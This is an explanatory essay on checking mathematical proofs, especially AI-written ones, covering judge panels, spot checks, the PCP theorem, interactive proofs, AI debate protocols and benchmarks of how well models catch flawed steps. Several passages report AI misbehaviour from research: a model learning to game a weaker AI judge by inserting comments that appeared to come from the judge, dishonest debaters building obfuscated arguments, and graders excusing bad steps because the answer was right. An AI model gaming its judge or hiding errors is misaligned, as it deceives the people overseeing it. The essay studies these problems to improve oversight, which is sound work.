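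When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with similar individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Across all the questions, the panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. The questions were about everyday sentences, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer, so the exact figures may not carry over to mathematics.

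In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing a single verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On a set of science questions, the same change reduced that share by a quarter. Voting favours the verdict most judges already give, so it helps when most of them detect the error and can hurt when most miss it.

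A model is an especially poor judge of its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that, when asked to write and assess a proof together, tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker found faults. Its developers then rewarded it for admitting errors. An and colleagues found that having the same model check the proof in a separate session reduced the bias but did not remove it. Yet the 17 correct verdicts in their later test came from a system that used the same model, GPT-5.5, to write and check the proofs. Good instructions and a strong model can evidently make up for some of the weaknesses that the writer and checker share.

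Changing how a model checks a solution can help more than repeating the same check. OSVerify has a model first search for possible errors, then judge each one separately. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* compares this method with repeated votes by the same model. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with false rejections limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected 70% of the wrong solutions and voting rejected 38%.

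Different kinds of checker can also be combined. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a method that combines scores from many unreliable checkers. When Iyengar used Weaver's scores to choose answers, 86–93% of the chosen answers to the competition problems were right, compared with about 81% for the AI judges. On the science questions, only 43% were right, fewer than with a single judge.

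A second proof of the same theorem can be better evidence than a second reading of the first. Suppose again that 2% of steps are bad. A single 20-step proof contains an error 33% of the time. Two 10-step proofs that reach the theorem by separate routes both contain errors only about 3% of the time, and the theorem holds if either proof is valid. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) makes a similar argument in terms of probability, in which each new line of support raises confidence if it is more likely to appear when the theorem is true than when it is false.

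Viteri and DeDeo apply this idea within individual proofs, where many lines of reasoning may support the same claim. They modelled 48 computer-assisted proofs as networks and found that belief in the theorem could come close to certainty even if one step in a hundred was unreliable. But their model describes how people become confident, and people can become confident of false claims in the same way. The steps in a real proof may also share a hidden weakness. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if the model proposing an argument and the model checking it both accepted the lemma. Two proofs that relied on that lemma would both fail, even if all their other steps were different.

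## Can an argument be verified without reading all of it?

A referee who has time to check only 50 steps of a 1,000-step proof could pick those 50 at random. If 100 of the steps are bad, the referee has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If ten are bad, the chance falls to 40%, and if only one is bad, it is 5%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad step, the referee would have to read 950 steps. Since one bad step can invalidate a whole proof, this kind of spot check offers little protection.

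Spot checks work better for arguments whose conclusions would still hold despite a few errors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, discuss a claim that people would believe if most published papers on a question supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and an AI reports that 66 support the claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so the AI has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a 25% chance of finding a false report, and checking 17 has a more than 99% chance. But if the AI reports that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could overturn the result, so a checker has to look at all 50. A proof is usually like the second case, because every step has to hold.

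### Answers that anyone can test directly

Sometimes a reader can ignore the argument because the answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found them, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, and anyone can multiply them to confirm the result. Computer scientists call such evidence a *short certificate*.

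A counterexample can also be a short certificate. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in 1966 when their computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. An explicit construction can also serve as a certificate, as with the record set of 512 points that a language model helped to find.

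*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses an example from logic, the task of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)". It is true if A and C are true and B is false, which a reader can confirm by substitution. An AI could likewise list the values for a formula with 100 variables. But if the AI claims that no choice of values works, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations to rule out, and nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every such formula.

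Claims that something never happens usually have this problem, and failing to find an exception proves little. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257. Some "never" claims do have short certificates. For example, calling a number prime means that no smaller number above 1 divides it, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. But there is no general method for producing them, so most claims of this kind need an argument.

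### How the PCP theorem makes spot checks work

In the early 1990s computer scientists discovered that spot checks can work for any formal proof if someone first rewrites it in a special way. This result is called the *PCP theorem*, after "probabilistically checkable proofs". The checker reads a fixed number of symbols at randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correctly rewritten proof. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, the checker rejects at least 99% of the time, whatever text it receives.

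The rewriting spreads every error across the text. Suppose a proof consists of 1,000 numbers, one for each step. In arithmetic modulo the prime 1,000,003, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 takes those values at x = 1, 2, …, 1,000. The author writes out a table of this polynomial's values at all 1,000,003 points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 999 agree at no more than 999 points, so changing one of the original numbers changes more than 99.9% of the table.

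The checker has no correct table to compare this one with, so the encoding also turns the rules of proof into equations. Let E be a polynomial, calculated from the table, that equals zero at a step's position exactly when the step obeys the rules. All 1,000 steps are then correct exactly when some polynomial Q satisfies

E(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 1,000) × Q(x).

The author supplies Q, and the checker tests the equation at a random x. If any step is wrong, no Q can make the two sides the same polynomial, so they disagree at almost every x. The full method also has to test whether the submitted table comes from a polynomial, since a cheat might submit one that doesn't. It needs further encoding to reduce the reading to a fixed number of symbols.

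None of this works for ordinary prose, because the equations require an exact statement of the theorem and exact rules for every step, and an English proof has neither. An error in prose also stays in one place. If an author writes "positive" where the proof needs "not negative", the other pages don't change. Translating the proof into a formal language would solve this, but then an ordinary proof-checking program could usually read all of it. The PCP theorem is more useful when reading everything would take too long. Cryptographers already widely use related methods, known as SNARKs, to check long computations, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate*.

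### Checking by asking questions

In an *interactive proof*, a checker with limited abilities questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Suppose an AI claims that two networks, each with thousands of points, have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Trying every relabelling is hopeless, but the checker can do the following:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two networks.
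2. Relabel its points at random and send the result to the AI.
3. Ask which of the two networks it came from.

If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful AI can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the relabelled network is equally likely to have come from either one, so the AI can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

The checker learns that the claim is almost certainly true, but the evidence is not what Easwaran calls transferable. A written record of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the checker and the AI could have agreed on the answers beforehand.

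Interactive proofs exist for a huge range of problems, including many that would take far too long to solve directly. However, the classical results apply only to computations specified mathematically. Chen and colleagues point out that many tasks for AI depend on human judgment, such as deciding whether each passage of a long contract is acceptable. A checker can ask people for their judgments but can't write those judgments as equations. Other researchers proved in 2025 that no interactive proof method can handle every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to verify them all.

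Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough when a small share of wrong judgments would not change the result. The number of judgments to verify then depends mainly on the size of that share. They suggest that redundancy could make some tasks meet this condition, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

### Letting two AI systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human judge follows only the part of the argument they dispute.

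*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large software change. One AI writes the code, and a second says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function line by line, and the second disputes one line, which relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different. The judge only has to find out which version is installed.

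When one system writes out a whole calculation, a judge can check it by reading only a tiny part. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate about a circuit, in which every step combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step it claims is wrong. With about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. The analysis assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the second can always find an error if there is one.

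Real AI systems are not all-powerful. Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them honest. Meeting that condition depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairings, adding a critic reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, and in the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

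Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Talking to a single AI adviser did not improve accuracy.

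Debate can also make it harder for a model to learn to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems from rewards given by a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned tricks such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. When a critic trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

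In early runs with no word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the researchers also had to restrain the critic, limiting its critiques to 150 words. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so the experiment shows that debate can improve answers, but not that it ensures valid reasoning.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Before these experiments, Barnes and Christiano had tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, as described in *Debate update* (2020). They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but not the one they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

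They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime and then explain why the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. At least one of those statements is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could find a factor by trying different values of X, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

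Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that errors in the proof about the test are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence that there isn't one. Their physics debates were harder to resolve. There, a dishonest debater could defend a wrong answer by choosing a supporting claim that was probably true if the answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer was wrong. The debater then defended that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument probably contained several plausible but false claims, and the debater didn't know which ones were false.

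A judge can't reject all long arguments in which every part matters, because honest arguments can also take this form. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 parts. A judge who checks only a few parts of an obfuscated argument will probably find them all correct, as they would be in an honest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks would expose an error, either because the argument is small or because it fails only when many parts are wrong.

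The difficulty is greatest when the full argument is too large to write out, so the debaters can expand only selected parts. If a proof is already written out, an AI critic can at least test every step.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 reply, *prover-estimator debate*, changes who has to find the mistake:

1. The *prover* splits a claim into a few subclaims.
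2. The *estimator* says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how those chances depend on one another.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a statement that a person can judge.

The prover earns rewards for finding errors in the estimates. If neither system can find the flaw in a bad argument, the estimator wins.

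Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of a large number into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor and still give no chance that all ten claims are true. When the prover picks a range, it will probably be one without a factor, so the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten in the same way, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

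An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim that might come up and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a claim needs support from a majority of a large set of papers and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 99.

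The estimator can beat a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. But it can't distinguish an unstable honest argument from an obfuscated one, so the protocol rejects both, which avoids false acceptances but increases false rejections. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

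The main theorem in the original paper contained an error in its definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's authors.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but thought it shouldn't change people's views about obfuscated arguments much. Barnes objected that the original problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that the protocol doesn't do this for the examples in the 2020 post. This objection seems right, though a method that reliably rejects bad arguments is still useful if people can often find stable arguments for what they know. Barnes also suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

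The guarantees may also be hard to achieve in practice. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that an honest prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to choose. An early experiment used the protocol to train language models on multiple-choice questions about long texts, but the models did not behave as the theory required. The researchers attributed this partly to a mismatch between the theory and how such models learn, not just to the experiment's small scale.

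In October 2026 Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. A critic first calculates ρ, a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims, and wins immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues from there. The critic never needs to know which subclaim is false. If the original claim is false, a debate with d levels exposes the error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, provided the human judgment at the end is correct. This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

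With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates would expose a false claim at least 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 statements.

Long proofs don't allow this reduction in work. Li and colleagues prove that the work must grow at least in proportion to ρᵈ if the systems can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. Suppose the prover splits a 1,024-step proof in half, then splits each half again, and so on for ten levels. Both halves must always hold, so ρ is 2 at every level and ρᵈ is 1,024. Finding one bad step then takes about as much work as reading the whole proof. An AI critic can do that reading and show the judge a single disputed step, but the verdict then depends on whether the critic can find the bad step.

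## How reliably do people and AI models find a faulty step?

In 2008 the education researcher Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians read short arguments and decide whether they were valid proofs. When a step looked doubtful, they sometimes proved it rigorously and sometimes tried it on an example. How they checked also depended on whether a student or a mathematician had written the argument. In later work by Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, mathematicians described "zooming out" to judge the main idea of a proof instead of reading every line.

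Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock challenged this account in 2012 by tracking the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they read proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more than the students did, which suggests that they were working out why one line followed from another. Inglis and Alcock found little sign that the mathematicians skimmed the proof first. The two pairs of researchers later argued about how to interpret the data.

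Both may be right about different kinds of reading. The eye-tracking study used short proofs, whereas the mathematicians who talked about zooming out were describing how they read published work. A person can read a ten-line proof line by line but read a fifty-page paper mainly for its idea.

Careful readers also disagree. In a 2013 study by the same four researchers, 109 research mathematicians read a short argument from undergraduate calculus and were divided over whether it was valid. Those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised.

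Publication also doesn't guarantee that referees have checked every step of a proof. Tanswell and Berg cite several studies of peer review indicating that referees often don't check whether proofs are correct, or don't check thoroughly. Some referees judge a proof partly by whether the author has used the right tools for the problem.

### The reverse centaur argument

Tanswell and Berg think these habits will serve mathematicians badly when an AI writes the proof. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's distinction between a *centaur*, in which a person does the thinking and a machine helps, and a *reverse centaur*, in which the machine does the main work and a person watches for mistakes. A chess grandmaster training with a computer is a centaur, and a driver supervising a car's autopilot is a reverse centaur. People are bad at watching for mistakes because they have to stay alert through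 long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

Tanswell and Berg give three reasons why an AI proof is harder to check than a human one:

- The errors can be anywhere. Mathematicians know where their colleagues tend to slip, so they can relax during standard passages. A language model may make a mistake in a passage that no competent author would get wrong.
- The writing is fluent. Readers normally take polished mathematical prose as a sign that the author knows the subject, but a model can imitate the style without the knowledge.
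- The errors become rarer as models improve, so readers find it harder to keep looking for them.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. The First Proof referees complained that AI solutions hurried over the hardest step, which counts against the point because an experienced reader would look there anyway. For example, one solution simply asserted that an operation on certain geometric spaces reverses the relation the problem asked about. But Barkallah and colleagues, who collected errors from those referees' reports, also list a solution that wrongly defined a standard object, and a reader might easily skip a sentence like that.

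The third point is plausible, but better models can still lead to more trustworthy proofs. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 steps are bad and an alert reader misses 10% of them, so two get through. If a better model makes one bad step per 1,000 and a bored reader misses half of those, only one bad step per 2,000 gets through. The reader has become worse at checking, but the checked proofs contain a quarter as many errors. As the model improves, the human check becomes less useful, and the risk is that people will keep relying on it as much as before.

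Tanswell and Berg also assume that a checker mostly follows the AI's reasoning, but a well-known AI proof from 2026 shows that checkers can take a more active role.

### How experts checked the unit distance proof

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. He found that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the number of pairs always at most n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

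Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, describe how nine mathematicians dealt with the proof. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people had then used OpenAI's Codex software to improve the explanation. The nine didn't just mark this text as right or wrong. They wrote a shorter and somewhat more general proof of their own, built around two lemmas:

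1. Take a regular array of points, called a lattice, in a space with many dimensions. If it contains enough points whose coordinates all have absolute value 1, then projecting part of the lattice onto a plane gives a set with many unit distances.
2. Certain systems of numbers that extend the rational numbers contain many elements with the required property, and these elements supply the lattices.

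When the mathematicians rewrote the proof, they found that parts of it were unnecessary. The model had controlled how a whole collection of prime numbers behaved in its number systems. After reading the proof, Will Sawin, one of the nine, realised that a single prime was enough, and the new version uses the prime 101. The model had also built its number systems from a type of extension based on the number 3, although a type based on 2 is simpler to write down. The mathematicians couldn't tell why, and found only a remark in the reasoning trace that the simpler type might bring "nuisances", but they didn't need an explanation to judge the proof.

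Even their digested version leaves small details to the reader. Its last inequality requires that 18r³/π, where r is 510,510, become strictly larger when rounded up to a whole number. It does, because π is irrational and so 18r³/π can't already be a whole number. The paper doesn't mention this, though the nine could reasonably expect their readers to see it. The resulting ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

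This case counts against the claim that people can't properly check a difficult AI proof. Reconstructing an argument depends less on vigilance than watching for slips does. The mathematicians also had reason to be suspicious, because perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. They could trace the main ideas to earlier work in number theory, so the material was familiar once they had found the right specialists.

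It is much weaker evidence about how many errors such experts would miss, because this proof was correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later version of the proof in Lean that takes only two older theorems as given. Nine leading mathematicians also couldn't give the same attention to each of the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October. For most AI proofs, the first checker will probably be another AI model.

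### Can AI models spot bad reasoning behind a right answer?

To measure how well a checker finds faulty steps, researchers need arguments with known flaws, and they need to stop the checker from using the final answer as a shortcut. A model that solves the problem itself and gets a different answer can detect that something is wrong without locating the error.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, avoided this problem by putting flaws in the reasoning while keeping the right answer. Their collection, VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), contains 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, with four types of flaw.

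| Flaw | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question no longer gives the size of a class, but the solution still starts from 24 students. | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | The solution adds 22 and 11 hours before showing where either number comes from. | 259 |
| Missing step | A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between stops without mentioning the 15. | 228 |
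| Circular reasoning | The solution declares that there must be 20 trucks, citing a made-up "Law of Categorical Consistency". | 256 |

Nine models solved the original problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and six marked examples. The researchers counted any grade below 3 as catching the flaw. This criterion is generous, because a model could take off a mark for the wrong reason. As controls, the models also graded 861 correct solutions and 861 solutions with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer.

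Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the correct solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. GPT o1, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, caught 25.2% of these, GPT 5 caught 51.6%, and DeepSeek R1 caught 53.7%. The best two were Claude Fable 5 at 83.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.9%. The other four, including the recent GPT 6 Astra, fell between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini.

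The models caught most of the circular solutions. Many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all of them did badly when a step was missing. They also missed more flaws in the harder problems.

The researchers gave 195 adults in the United States a smaller version of the test with only the easier school problems. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | People's accuracy |
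|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% |
| Grading a correct solution | 83.1% |
| Grading a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Grading a right answer with flawed reasoning | 74.5% |

People were only about six points less accurate at grading the flawed solutions than at solving problems, whereas GPT 5's accuracy fell by more than 40 points. People spent less time on grading than on solving. The models wrote more text when grading the flawed solutions than when solving problems, so shorter responses don't explain their lower accuracy.

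The participants also marked down 17% of the correct solutions, while the models never marked down more than 9.5%, so people aren't necessarily better checkers in general. The average of the scores for correct solutions and for flawed ones with right answers is 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT 5, and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5. The best current models beat these participants even though the models had harder problems. But the participants were ordinary adults, so we can't tell from this comparison how professional mathematicians would have done.

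### Do models check the answer and then excuse the steps?

Sun and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from an *answer confirmation bias*, in which a model finds that the answer is right and then judges the steps that lead to it too leniently. They offer three kinds of evidence.

First, they used another AI model to classify what the graders wrote while working, or a summary of it where the developer hides the full text. The graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. At the flawed step, they either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and excused it. DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution about the cyclist never mentioned the 15 miles, but wrote that the student must have "internally used the 15-mile information" and called the omission minor. Such excuses largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong.

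These classifications are rough, since they matched human ones only about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that reasoning traces can be misleading.

Sun and colleagues also examined the internal activity of four smaller models with published weights. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that reads this activity, to tell valid solutions from invalid ones. For OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions that the model had graded correctly, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

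A simpler explanation for that result is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict. It was trained only on solutions that the model had graded correctly, so the verdict always matched the truth. Such a probe would be wrong about every solution the model graded incorrectly, even if the model had no representation of validity to corrupt.

The third kind of evidence, an experiment, is more convincing. The researchers took flawed solutions that had the right answer and that a model had wrongly accepted, and changed only the answer, from N to N + 1. They ran the model on the changed solutions and recorded its internal activity at the answer. Then they ran it on the original solutions but substituted the recorded activity, so that the model processed the right answer as if it were wrong.

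| Model | Verdict changed after editing the written answer | Verdict changed after substituting the internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% |

A checker that judged only the steps would have rejected both versions. These models often rejected the bad reasoning only when the answer looked wrong, so the right answer helped the bad steps pass. But a wrong answer is an extra error, and a model may reject a solution for that reason without finding the original flaw. The experiment shows that the answer affects the verdict, but not that the models could find the bad step if they ignored the answer.

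This bias matters less for a new theorem, because the checker has no known answer to compare the proof with. But a model may still find the theorem plausible, or be able to prove it another way, and then excuse gaps in the proof it is checking.

### Are all of these solutions really invalid?

One of the shuffled solutions is for a problem about someone who watched a 52-hour show from Monday to Friday. He watched 12 hours on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 6 on Wednesday, for a total of 22. On Thursday he watched half that total, 11 hours, which left 19 for Friday. The solution contains the necessary calculations but starts with the total for Monday to Thursday, which depends on later steps. GPT-5.4 gave it full marks, commenting that the order was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw.

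The solution is badly presented, but its conclusion follows from its premises. A reader can rearrange the statements in a few seconds so that each one comes after everything it relies on.

The model still failed its task, because the grading instructions include a shuffled solution that scores 1 out of 3 for "a significant error in reasoning". Shuffling a long proof could also make it impossible to follow. But for shuffled steps, the test measures both whether models follow the grading instructions and whether they can recognise an invalid inference.

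The line is also unclear in one of the circular solutions. It includes the made-up law about trucks and other pompous nonsense, but it also correctly states that 20 and its double, the number of cars, add up to 60 vehicles. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and wrongly credited the student with an equation that the student hadn't written. But the solution does check its own answer, so full marks are less absurd than they first appear.

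Missing steps raise a similar question, since every ordinary proof leaves something out. Participants scored close to chance on solutions with a missing step, perhaps because many of them filled in the missing subtraction without thinking. Missing premises are the clearest cases, because no rearrangement or obvious extra line can repair the solution. For example, if a question doesn't give the size of the class, a solution that uses a class size of 24 has invented a fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than other models on missing premises in particular.

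### Models trained to judge individual steps

Developers have tried to improve step checking by training models specifically for it. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* popularised the *process reward model*, which scores every step of a solution. OpenAI trained its model on about 800,000 labels from people. Because such labels are expensive, later developers often produced them automatically, by having a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. A bad step can get a good score this way if the model corrects the error later. Sun and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why process reward models also did badly on VAIR. A Qwen process reward model with 7 billion parameters caught 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers, and only 49% of those with a missing step. General-purpose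 models given careful instructions now do much of this checking.

### Finding errors in competition and research proofs

*Hard2Verify*, a 2025 benchmark, is closer to real proof checking than school problems, which have short solutions ending in a single number. It contains 200 solutions that leading AI models wrote to 80 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad or the Putnam competition, with a label for every step. A checker has to identify which steps are wrong and gets no credit for just sensing that the proof fails.

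Barkallah and colleagues used this benchmark to test pseudo-formalisation, their method of rewriting a proof as separate blocks with explicit premises. They compared it with asking the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, to grade the numbered steps. They ran each method eight times and rejected any step it faulted at least once. Both methods caught around 90% of the bad steps, but pseudo-formalisation wrongly faulted 28% fewer good steps per proof.

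They also tried checking the original steps one at a time, with and without the rest of the solution in view, but neither version worked as well as the full method. Versions that kept the rewriting but left out the separate check of each block, or the check that the rewriting was accurate, still beat the simple grader. So much of the benefit seems to come from stating clearly what each part of the proof assumes and concludes.

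Research papers were much harder. The researchers collected 100 papers posted between 2023 and 2025 whose authors had later announced a correction to a particular result. Some mistakes were harmless. In one paper, another mathematician had pointed out a miscalculation in a lemma, and the main results still held after the correction. But in another, the proof of a lemma failed, and the authors no longer knew whether their main theorem was true.

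| Material | Known errors | Share that pseudo-formalisation found |
|---|---|---|
| AI solutions to competition problems | Step labels for 200 solutions | About 90%, after eight runs |
| Research papers with later corrections | 109 errors in 100 papers | Roughly 60%, after eight runs |
| AI solutions from First Proof's second round | 24 errors in 16 solutions | 66% after one run, 71% after more |

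The last row comes from a stricter test of a stronger model, GPT 5.5, which had to explain each error correctly as well as find it. The simple grader found 54% of these errors and gained almost nothing from further runs. With only 24 errors in the test, the difference between 66% and 54% is about three errors, which is weak evidence for the method. The overall level is more informative, because even a strong model with careful instructions and web access missed about a third of the errors that referees had found.

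Some of the checkers' objections matched no known error. On the First Proof solutions, the referees had also made about 77% of the objections from pseudo-formalisation. The checkers made several unmatched objections per research paper. Some of these may point to real mistakes that the authors haven't noticed, but a specialist would have to check them.

These results look worse than those from the earlier test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 First Proof solutions. But in that test the model only had to give a verdict on each proof, and a checker can correctly reject a bad proof after finding only one of its errors, or even for a mistaken reason.

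### Do checkers need to be large models?

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller ones that anyone can download. The models judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems from three collections. Human experts had already marked the proofs, and in the two collections marked out of 7, a proof counted as correct only if it scored 7.

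The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. The smallest Qwen model in the study scored 76.6%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%. The smaller models did worse almost entirely because they accepted more wrong proofs. On average, their rate of false acceptance was 13.3 percentage points higher, while the rates of false rejection differed by only 1.1 points.

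When the researchers asked for three verdicts on the same proof, the smaller models were also up to 25% less likely to give the same one each time. A user who asks only once may therefore get a verdict that the model would reverse on the next attempt.

Instructions to evaluate each proof strictly, step by step, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Under these instructions, the models accepted almost no wrong proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that models told to examine each step may overlook the larger structure that makes a step legitimate. For example, a line that looks unjustified by itself may be the start of a proof by contradiction.

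The researchers read the mistaken verdicts and found two common patterns. Sometimes the checker restated the bad inference in its own words and approved it. At other times it invented the missing justification and accepted the proof as if the author had supplied it. The second pattern is close to what DeepSeek R1 did with the cyclist's missing 15 miles, although these proofs had no numerical answer to confirm. So a model's ability to do mathematics can interfere with its checking, because it fills in a gap that it should report.

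One solution makes use of that habit. With a prompt called Proof Repair, the model is told to mend the proof and then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Claude Code produced this and 11 other prompts through an automated search. Across all 12 prompts, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model identified all but a handful of the errors in 140 wrong proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, it found only 108. These counts may be slightly off, because the researchers used another AI model to describe the errors and inspected only 15 of its descriptions.

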